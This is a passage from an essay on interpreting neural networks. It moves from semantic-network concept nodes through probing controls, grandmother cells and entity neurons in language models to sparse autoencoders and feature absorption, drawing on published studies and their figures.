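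The resulting labels are often unreliable. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automatic labels don't match what the features do, either when a text activates them or when researchers activate them artificially. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats its own labels as brief reference points for the reader, not as definitive names. This caution seems right to me for such labels in general, since a bare identifier like G1073 at least doesn't mislead anyone.

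### Reading one node at a time

Even with grounding, an observer may not be able to read a single node in isolation. *Fox* and *pointy ears* help to define each other, and each has other neighbours. Taken literally, this would mean that reading one node requires reading them all. Holism, as philosophers call the view that meaning depends on a whole system, has awkward consequences. Learning something new about bees would change the meaning of *flower*, and through it that of *garden*. Two networks that differed in any link might have no idea exactly in common.

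Grounding at least removes the circularity. Suppose, for illustration, that a node's meaning is a weighted blend of the things it links to. Let *fox* (F) get half its meaning from *pointy ears* (E) and half from a sensory event *a*. Let *pointy ears* get a fifth of its meaning from *fox* and the rest from a sensory event *b*. Then

F = ½E + ½*a* and E = ⅕F + ⅘*b*.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives F = 5⁄9 *a* + 4⁄9 *b*, and so E = 1⁄9 *a* + 8⁄9 *b*. Each node helps to define the other, yet both have exactly one solution in terms of outside events. Without the sensory events, the equations would reduce to F = E and E = F, which any meaning would satisfy. The blend is a crude model, since it ignores roles and the difference between "and" and "or", but it shows that nodes can define each other and still have definite meanings.

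Weights are a second reason not to fear that any small change elsewhere will transform a node's meaning, because they limit how much one distant node can matter. If every link in a chain carries a fifth of a node's meaning, a neighbour three links away contributes less than 1%. However, there are many such neighbours, so the surrounding network as a whole still matters a great deal. The number network has about four incoming links per node. If each carried a fifth of the node's meaning, and the remaining fifth came directly from the outside world, about half of the meaning would come from events that reach the node through three or more links.

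Woods replies that not every link defines a node. He contrasts JOHN with S13472, a node for John selling Mary a book. S13472 gets all its meaning from its links to the seller, the buyer, the book and the act of selling, so anyone who can read those four nodes can read it too. JOHN already stands for a particular man who works down the hall. Adding that he hit Mary tells us more about John without changing who the node stands for.

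Evans and Collins can't make this distinction as sharply, because in their scheme every link contributes to meaning. They could give a newly learned fact a low weight, so that it changes the node's meaning only slightly. That would probably give an observer a usable label, but it wouldn't show exactly when a node has come to stand for something else.

Semantics is usually understood as relating uninterpreted markers to a second domain that interprets them. In *What Did You Mean by That?*, William Rapaport treats the two domains as a single system, so the relations between them become relations within that system. This might be a sufficient account of meaning for a network whose sensory nodes are part of the system, but an outside observer still has to match the system's markers to words.

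In practice, the observer can present many inputs and record when a node responds, instead of tracing every link. The holist worry then becomes the practical worry that the label may go out of date if the network keeps learning.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

If a concept has its own node, an observer who has identified that node can decode the concept by looking at one activation. For a distributed code, researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples of the concept. High accuracy may mean that the network represents the concept, but it may also mean that the probe has learned the task for itself.

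Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to test how much a probe could be learning by itself rather than reading from the network. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, so every occurrence of "run" might get the tag 12, whether it is a noun or a verb. Since the tags follow no linguistic rule, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

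| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real tags alone. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words and memorise their tags.

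*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later questioned whether random tags isolate the probe's contribution. It tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a model can't already encode information about random tags. A random tag depends only on the word, so a probe that has learned the assignment can work out the tag from any activations that preserve the word's identity.

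*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the difficulty of decoding along with its accuracy. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that follow a simple pattern in the activations take fewer bits than labels the probe has to memorise. The paper's probes did not need the tuning that Hewitt and Liang used to make theirs selective.

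Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, change the meaning of the data instead of assigning labels at random. They use a language model trained on short programs that move a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. The training text shows the grid before and after each program, but never the steps in between. They train one probe to recover those steps and, for comparison, another to recover the steps that would have occurred if the commands had meant something else. If the alternative steps are no harder to learn but the first probe is more accurate, the difference must come from the model. They conclude that the model had learned to represent the hidden steps.

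Their setup also shows a limit on identification, because different accounts of what happened between the first grid and the last can explain the same training text equally well. In one account, for example, the robot might jump elsewhere after one command and return during the next. When such accounts disagree about a hidden step, the text cannot determine which one a model ought to learn, much as the erased diagram could not determine which segment was which.

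Researchers still use control tasks, and now tailor them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, which is good evidence that they decode more than position but does not show whether the model uses what they decode.

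### Decoding without use

A concept node can be active without affecting anything. The *red or yellow* node, for example, sends too little input to switch on either colour by itself, so an observer may correctly decode it, switch it off and see no change. But if *red* is on because it also receives input from another node, switching off *red or yellow* may turn *red* off too. Whether the network uses a concept can depend on what else is active, so a test in one context may miss its use in another.

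Whether a model uses a concept that a probe can read also depends on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layers, a probe can read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent patches of the image, but changing those parts doesn't affect the answer. By then, the model appears to have stopped passing information from the patches to the place where it forms its answer. In the middle layers, the parts that represent patches containing objects do influence the answer, although a probe can barely read the count from them.

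This second result complicates the common view, stated explicitly in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), that decodability is necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. A patch that contains one object can contribute to the total without representing it. The view may still be right about the count itself, but a probe's failure to read the final answer from part of the network doesn't show that the part has no causal role.

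Readable directions can also be misleading about which features a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe for true and false statements into features. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones the model used. The researchers found substantially more of the features it did use when they took account of how features activate on actual inputs.

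Deleting the direction a probe has found, to see whether the model does worse without it, may not remove the information from the layer. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why. Suppose a layer stores the same yes-or-no value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, *y*). The model's performance collapses if it also reads the first copy, but does not change if it reads the second. In both cases a new probe can still recover *y*, so the test has not shown what the model would do without the information.

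Jiang found this pattern in networks trained on tasks such as parity, which asks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and tracking a sequence of rearrangements. Jiang trained a probe, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this with new probes until they could do no better than chance or 100 directions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, this removed between 78% and 98% of the network's performance above chance, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%. Deleting a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which on its own might suggest that the networks hardly used what the probes could read.

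In one training run, by contrast, Jiang deleted 23 directions from a network trained on parity, and the network still solved the task. A new probe scored 51.4% after the deletion, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The procedure removes only information that a linear probe can read, so the answer may have remained in the network in another form.

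## Single neurons that stand for one thing

The networks in Jiang's experiments kept usable information in many directions, so no single part could count as the node for the answer. Evans and Collins's network has a node for every idea only because its designers put the nodes there. Learning might produce similar nodes without a designer if a network performs better by reserving one unit for one thing. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether brains contain such units, known as "grandmother cells". In April 2026, researchers reported good candidates in a language model.

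### Four tests for a single unit

Suppose someone claims that a certain unit stands for dogs. The claim could involve any of four properties:

- **Selectivity:** the unit responds to dogs and to little else.
- **Invariance:** it responds to dogs in many forms, such as photographs from different angles, drawings and perhaps the written word.
- **Necessity:** without the unit, the network can no longer do things that depend on recognising dogs.
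- **Sufficiency:** switching the unit on makes the network behave as if a dog were present.

A spare copy of a dog unit would be perfectly selective and invariant, but the network could do without it.

Even selectivity is hard to measure. In a set of a million pictures, divided into 1,000 categories of equal size, a unit might switch on for 100 of the 1,000 dog pictures and for 999 of the 999,000 others. One measure takes the unit's mean activation for dogs, subtracts its mean for everything else, and divides by the sum of the two. The means are 0.1 and 0.001, so the unit scores 0.98 out of 1. Yet it misses 90% of the dogs, and about 91% of the pictures that switch it on show something else. Another measure is the probability that a random dog picture activates the unit more than a random other picture does, counting ties as half. The unit scores 0.55 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance.

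*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports the same kind of disagreement in AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Different measures supported very different conclusions about the same units, and three of the measures, including the first described above, had misled researchers about how selective units were.

Any such measure also covers only the inputs that researchers have tried, so a unit that has responded only to dogs might also respond to something they haven't shown it. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) avoids this problem by training small networks on a simple task and presenting every possible pattern, which is impossible with a brain or a language model.

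### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The most famous candidates for grandmother cells come from eight patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from these electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. The researchers first showed each patient about 90 pictures. Later they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response.

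One unit responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. It scored a perfect 1 on the second measure above. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. In a third patient, who mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, one electrode picked up a group of neurons that responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The group seems to have responded to what the patient thought the pictures showed, although the buildings also look somewhat alike.

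Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 passed the test for invariance. But Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to conclude that single neurons stand for single things, because eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things, and half an hour of recording covers very few of the pictures a patient might recognise. They were also suspicious of having found the right picture for so many neurons so quickly.

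A rough calculation supports that last point. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responds to just one of them. If an experimenter shows the patient 100 of these, about 1% of neurons should respond. The recordings included 343 units that were clearly single neurons, so three or four should have responded, but 64 did. The researchers favoured people each patient knew well and pictures that had already produced responses, which inflates this figure, but probably not by enough to explain so large a gap.

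*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a review, reports that the Aniston neuron was later found to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. In *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) estimated that each familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 neurons in the region, or some two million neurons. They concluded that each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 different things.

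### Responding to a thing and coding for it

Some psychologists think grandmother cells should be taken more seriously. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, argued for localist models, by which he meant models in which some units have a single meaning, even if the models also contain distributed codes. Finding a distributed code somewhere in the brain therefore doesn't refute them. In reply, Plaut and McClelland, in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, objected to deciding in advance what units stand for. They preferred to let a model learn its task and then see which representations turned out to be useful.

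In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that neurons like the Aniston one support the localist side. In his view, a neuron can respond to several things as long as it *codes for* only one. Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 with *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, in which they take "codes for" to be a claim about where the brain keeps its knowledge. They illustrate this with a model of reading that has one unit per word. Each word activates several units; the input *blur*, for example, also partly activates the unit for *blue*. But only the connections of the *time* unit encode the fact that *time* is a word, and the model loses that fact if the unit is deleted. Because activity can spread over many units even when the knowledge behind it belongs to one, recordings of what makes a neuron fire can't establish where the knowledge is.

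Plaut and McClelland also raise the problem of untested inputs, using a study of monkeys in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces. A localist might say that the other 849 stand for faces the experimenters didn't show. By the same reasoning, the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too.

Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the 2008 estimate might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the estimate concerns distinct stimuli, and that a neuron responds to at least 0.2% of them. If a single thing made up 0.2% of everything a patient could recognise, the patient could recognise only 500 things. I think this refutes Bowers's suggestion.

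Plaut and McClelland's most general objection is that "one thing" has no clear boundaries. They ask whether Bowers has a neuron for the piece of toast he ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. He had never seen that piece before, so he must have recognised it from experience with other toast. A single unit for toast in general would solve this, but there are many kinds of bread and many ways to toast it. Wherever a localist stops adding units, the most specific units will still group together some things that a person sometimes needs to tell apart. If every piece of toast has its own unit instead, recognising a new piece depends on many units together, which they count as distributed knowledge.

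In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers replies that the theory covers only familiar things that a person can identify. A person needs a neuron for a particular tulip only if they can tell it from other tulips, and otherwise a general tulip neuron is enough. He gives the same answer to a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, which found that about 200 neurons in monkeys jointly encode human faces. The monkeys did not know the faces, so no version of the theory predicts a neuron for each.

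That answers the worry about numbers, but not the one about distinctions that matter only sometimes. Evans and Collins's scheme handles such distinctions better, because an individual tulip can have its own instance node as well as a link to the type node. But this commits them to far more than Bowers defends, since he needs nodes only for things a person can identify.

### Selective units in trained networks

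Artificial networks let researchers check every unit. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* found no unit in AlexNet that responded to every member of a category and to nothing else. Earlier work had found such units in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. These units may have developed because the recurrent networks had to represent several items at once, and giving each item its own unit prevents cross-talk. AlexNet identifies one picture at a time, so it would have less need for separate units.

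On this explanation, concept nodes should be of some use in language models, since a paragraph often mentions several people and places. But training may not find such a solution, and the benefit may not be worth the extra units.

Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) looked for single-concept units in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from an emergency department and used diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each code, they ranked all 2,304 units by how much their activations revealed about it. A unit's surprisal for a code is −log(*r*/2,304), where *r* is its rank, so the top-ranked unit has the highest surprisal. Its selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the codes.

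The best result was a unit with a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations. Its surprisal of 6.13 ranked fifth, so four other units were more informative about malformations but less specific to them. Another unit ranked first for transport accidents, with the maximum surprisal of 7.74, but its selectivity was only 0.30. The most informative unit for a concept can therefore differ from the most selective one. Knauer and Rodner found a statistically significant unit in two of four prediction tasks and concluded that none of the units was a true grandmother cell. The scores also depend on the list of codes, because responding to a concept that isn't on the list doesn't lower a unit's score. The study included no interventions to test whether the model used these units.

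### Entity cells in a language model

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for single-concept units in language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector that passes through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer compares this vector with a pattern and adds a fixed vector of its own to it, more strongly the better the match. Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to one person, place or other named thing, and called them entity cells.

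They took 200 popular entities and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded every neuron's activation and converted it to a standard score *z*, which measures how far the activation lies from that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. The candidate for each entity was the neuron with the highest stability score,

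*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*),

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The score rewards neurons that respond strongly and do so by about the same amount in each prompt.

With only two prompts per entity, consistency can outweigh strength of response. A neuron with *z* values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. One with values of 3.00 and 3.02 responds far less but scores about 906. Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, has about half a million neurons, so some will have two values this close by chance. The score also compares an entity only with generic text, not with other entities. A neuron that responded equally to every American president could therefore rank first for Obama. The ranking measures a limited kind of invariance, and evidence for selectivity has to come from elsewhere.

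In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The two exceptions were for *Power* and *Saw*, whose names are also ordinary words. The top neuron usually stayed the same when a name was written differently. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" had the same top neuron as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts.

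Yona and colleagues tested whether a neuron was necessary for recalling facts about an entity by multiplying its activation by a negative number. A multiplier of −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is the level for an unknown name. Recall of facts about Trump was still 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind, which required a substantial loss for the target entity without general disruption to the model.

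This is good evidence that the Obama neuron affects recall about Obama in particular, but weaker evidence that recall requires it. Multiplying by −3 reverses and triples the neuron's contribution, which is a bigger change than removing it. Suppose the model recognises Obama when the evidence in a vector exceeds 5, and that this neuron supplies 2 units while others supply 8. Removing the neuron leaves 8, which is still enough. Multiplying by −3 leaves 8 − 6 = 2, so recognition fails even though the neuron supplied only a fifth of the evidence.

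To test whether an entity's neuron was sufficient for answering questions about it, the researchers replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the vector at X to an average over entities, then activated one entity's neuron at that position. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five likeliest next tokens. Of 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, it answered 69 (63.3%) with the right neuron, but only two (1.8%) with the average vector alone or with another entity's neuron. Using several neurons per entity hardly helped, with 42 of 79 entities passing instead of 41.

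The contrast between the right neuron and a wrong one is the paper's best evidence that the neurons are selective. However, Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, from nine values between 1 and 200. If a neuron's average activation is 0.5 and its usual value for Obama is 4, a strength of 1 sets it to 4, but a strength of 16 sets it to 56.5, far above what the name normally produces. They acknowledge that choosing the best strength may make the results look too good. The test also starts from a vector that already represents an average entity, so the neuron only has to specify which entity it is.

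Of the 200 entities, 74 had a single neuron that passed both the ablation test and a criterion for successful injection. All 200 were popular entities, and Yona and colleagues found that single neurons worked less often for obscure ones.

The results also vary greatly between models. The researchers tested seven, each with seven to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions did not change the top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same developer, gave weaker results. The table compares the original Qwen2.5-7B with models from other developers, using up to five neurons per entity for injection.

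| Model | Passed ablation, of 200 | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, ablation also harmed recall of facts about the control entity, so even its 23 successes may be less specific than Qwen's. Other models may spread the same information over more neurons, or the method may just work better on Qwen. No replication or published criticism seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

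A study of a different task gives some reason to expect methods to disagree about which neuron matters. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) looked for the neurons that retrieve records about computer networks from a prompt. It ranked neurons by intervening on them and by correlation, and the two methods agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models. The paper attributes the disagreement to several neurons carrying the same fact.

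### One neuron for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid

Yona and colleagues list the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B for all 200 entities, and some neurons appear twice. Four pairs of names in the list end in the same word:

| Names | Top neuron | Passed ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Empire of Japan | same | both |
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | same | both |
| Troy, Helen of Troy | same | Troy only |
| Mexico, New Mexico | different | New Mexico only |

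The simplest explanation for the first three pairs is that the neuron responds to the word. The researchers measured activations at the last token of each name, which is "Madrid" for both the city and the football club. But the Paris neuron ranked first in several scripts, which suggests that at least some of these neurons respond to more than one string of letters. Mexico and New Mexico also have different neurons, even though their names end in the same word.

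Perhaps the neuron stands for the city, and the model uses it for the club because the club is based there. Similarly, the Empire of Japan is an earlier form of the Japanese state. Helen's case fits too. A neuron for the city of Troy would respond to the end of her name, but the model could get its facts about her in another way, so reversing the neuron would do less harm. But an ablation test can fail for other reasons, so a single case proves little.

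Better tests would separate a neuron's response to a word from its response to the thing the word names. Researchers could mention the Trojan prince Paris, who shares a name with the French capital, and see whether the Paris neuron responds. They could also refer to Atlético by its nickname, *Los Colchoneros*, and see whether the Madrid neuron responds. Recordings from human brains raise the same difficulty. *A theory of the brain* mentions one neuron that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not to other landmarks, and another that responded to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. Each pair has an obvious common description, but the next picture that the neuron responds to might not fit it.

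Evans and Collins's second criterion requires separate nodes for Madrid and Atlético because they are different ideas. A neuron that is simply on or off can't be the whole node for both. But a neuron could belong to two overlapping groups, with other neurons marking the difference, or it could respond at different strengths to the city and the club. Either way, an observer who saw only that the neuron was active wouldn't know which of the two the model had recognised.

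### Access and storage

It is also unclear how much the Obama neuron contributes to the model's information about Obama. The neuron adds the same vector whatever the question, and only the amount varies. Later parts of the model have to turn that vector into "Michelle" when the question is about his wife and "Hawaii" when it is about his birthplace. Yona and colleagues therefore describe entity cells as access points to facts that the model stores in distributed form elsewhere.

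Their experiments are compatible with this view but don't establish it. A vector with thousands of components can encode many facts, so the neuron's output could already contain Obama's wife and birthplace in a form that later layers only read out. One could test this by editing the later layers so that the model names a different birthplace for Obama, without changing the neuron, and then activating the neuron at X. If the neuron only gives access to facts stored in later layers, the model should produce the new birthplace. If the neuron's own output contains the birthplace, the model might still give the old one, at least where the edit hasn't changed how later layers read that output.

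If the access view is right, the neuron is still much like a concept node in Evans and Collins's sense, because their nodes also hold no facts themselves. Researchers would then need to separately decode the network that stores the facts about Obama.

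## Concepts spread over many neurons

Of the 200 entities that Yona and colleagues tested in Qwen2.5-7B, 126 had no single neuron that passed both tests. The model presumably represents those entities by patterns over many neurons. Researchers have long asked whether such patterns are separate things that could be found one at a time. In 1990, three philosophers argued that some networks that use such patterns contain no separate beliefs.

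### An argument that there is nothing to find

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from the way people ordinarily explain behaviour. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two reasons to go to the office, to send e-mail and to talk to her assistant, but go for only one of them. These examples support their first premise, that everyday psychology treats each belief or desire as a separate state that has a meaning, can be gained or lost on its own, and can cause an action on one occasion but not on another.

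A semantic network with a node for each stored fact fits this description. One can delete a fact without changing the others, or check which facts a search activated.

The second premise is that some neural networks do not fit it. Ramsey and colleagues trained a small one, Network A, to judge sixteen statements such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 weights and constants in all. After training, it judged all sixteen statements correctly. It also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", two statements it had not been trained on. Each answer depended on many weights, and each weight contributed to many answers. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's throughout, so no particular part of it held the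 extra fact.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether Network A's belief that dogs have fur caused a given answer. They argue that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but they take no position on whether it does. Their argument assumes that the network is a theory of psychology itself. If it described only the hardware, a psychology of separate beliefs could still run on that hardware.

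Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that such a network has no separate part for each statement, but denies that a statement's representation therefore has no causal role. Something scattered over many parts can still have a distinct effect. For example, a gene can cause a disease although biochemistry has no reason to treat the molecules that make it up as a unit. Egan also mentions a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation that is spread over the network. If that is right, a representation can be both spread out and separable, and each network needs its own test for separability.

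The philosopher Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, argues that talk of beliefs can usefully group together quite different mechanisms even if it picks out no discrete states. He also proposed a test for whether a belief caused an action, which is that the person would not have acted without it. Stich restates and criticises this test in *Do True Believers Exist?*, using the example of Inspector Clouseau, who believes that the morning train was out of service and infers from this that the butler is lying. Clouseau also believes that the butler's hotel was closed. Without the train belief, he might have reached the same conclusion from the hotel belief, so the test wrongly implies that the train belief did not cause his conclusion.

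Stich's objection applies to any method that relies only on removal, including the deletion experiments described earlier. Removing either belief alone changes nothing and removing both blocks the inference, so an observer can tell that each belief is sufficient but not which one Clouseau used. The observer would also have to see which belief was active at the time, which requires the two beliefs to have distinguishable states.

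### Patterns as separate states

Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that those states might be patterns of activation across the hidden units. In Network A, which has four hidden units, "Dogs have fur" produces the activations 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each statement produces its own set of four numbers, which defines a point in a four-dimensional space, and that point could be the network's code for the statement.

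Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs outlast patterns of activation. Someone may believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern at a time. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested identifying the lasting belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. But all these dispositions depend on the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to affect what happens while another does not.

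These replies are strong objections to treating patterns as stored beliefs, but much weaker objections to treating them as concepts. An interpretability researcher who asks whether a model is currently representing dogs is asking about its state at that moment. In Network A, for example, eight inputs encode the animal and the other eight encode the property, so *dog* has its own input pattern, although no separate part of the weights stores "Dogs have fur". Finding concepts in a network's activations would therefore not settle whether its weights store separate beliefs.

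A single point in activation space may also be too narrow to carry content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nicholas Shea's proposal that clusters of activation patterns carry it instead. Researchers could then compare content between networks with different numbers of units and test whether that content affects processing.

Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, but they say it is up to their critics to find one. Sparse autoencoders can be seen as an attempt to find such a code in activations.

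### A dictionary made by the analyst

Let **x** be the list of activations in one layer of a model. A sparse autoencoder has *F* features, usually many more than the layer has units. It first computes how active each feature is:

*f*ᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *c*ᵢ),

where **e**ᵢ is a list of weights and *c*ᵢ a constant. It then rebuilds the layer's activations by adding up the features' directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, and a fixed offset **b**:

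**x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights, constants, directions and offset to minimise the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each activation is multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖**d**ᵢ‖, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

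The result resembles a set of concept nodes. Each feature is a unit in the second network, with its own activation, and an analyst can label it. The weights **e**ᵢ determine what activates it, and **d**ᵢ determines what it contributes. But the features have no links to one another, whereas a node in Evans and Collins's scheme gets its meaning from such links. The model under study also runs without the dictionary, which the analyst builds afterwards. The analyst chooses *F* and λ, and so partly decides how many concepts are on the list.

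Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form of the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code or deception. Raising or lowering a feature's activation could change the model's output in the way the feature's label suggested.

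This is good evidence that a large network can have meaningful patterns that affect its behaviour, and that researchers can change these patterns one at a time. Templeton and colleagues add that finding a feature for deception doesn't show that the model deceives anyone, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

They also say their list is incomplete. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the three dictionaries, 2%, 35% and 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features, so a dictionary 32 times larger had only about 11 times as many live features. Rarer concepts tended to get their own feature only in larger dictionaries.

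### Why the dog is missing from the animals

Even a feature with a clear label may fail to respond to some of the things the label covers. Suppose a model represents *animal* and *dog* as unit vectors at right angles to each other. A text about a dog moves the model's state one step along both, while a text about another animal moves it one step along *animal* only. Two dictionaries can reconstruct these states exactly.

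| Text | Charge with features *animal* and *dog* | Charge with features *animal except dog* and *dog that is an animal* |
|---|---|---|
| Another animal | 1 | 1 |
| A dog | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the dog feature points halfway between the two original directions. One feature at strength 1.41 then replaces two at strength 1, which lowers the training loss. But the feature that an analyst would label "animal" no longer activates on dogs. Researchers call this absorption. In a related phenomenon called splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary, such as *maths*, becomes narrower features in a larger dictionary, such as *geometry* and *topology*.

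Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that the example follows from a general rule. In a dictionary that minimises this kind of loss, no feature can be active only when another feature is active. Every labrador is a dog, so an optimal dictionary can't keep separate features for both, whatever the angle between them. Splitting in a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the broader concept.

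In Evans and Collins's scheme, activity in a node for one dog should also activate *dog* and then *animal*. Absorption does the opposite, keeping the general feature off and putting a copy of the *animal* direction inside each specific feature. The two designs differ because type nodes reduce the number of links, whereas a sparse autoencoder reduces activity.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured the effect in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. They looked for features that detect the prefix *a*, and for narrower ones that detect *ab*, *ap* and so on. For each prefix, the table gives the percentage of cases on which a feature was active.

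| Dictionary size | Feature | *ah* | *ab* | *ap* | *as* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | *a* | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | *a* | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 2,048 | *ab* | 0 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,048 | *ap* | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| 2,048 | *as* | 3 | 0 | 0 | 78 |

In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature covers nearly everything that begins with *a*, but in a dictionary of 2,048, that feature misses most of the cases that have their own feature. The direction of the *ab* feature is a mixture of 0.85 parts *ab* and 0.36 parts *a*, like the dog feature that contains some *animal*. An analyst with only the larger dictionary might conclude that the model has a concept of beginning with *a* that inexplicably excludes *ab*.

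### Whether larger dictionaries settle down

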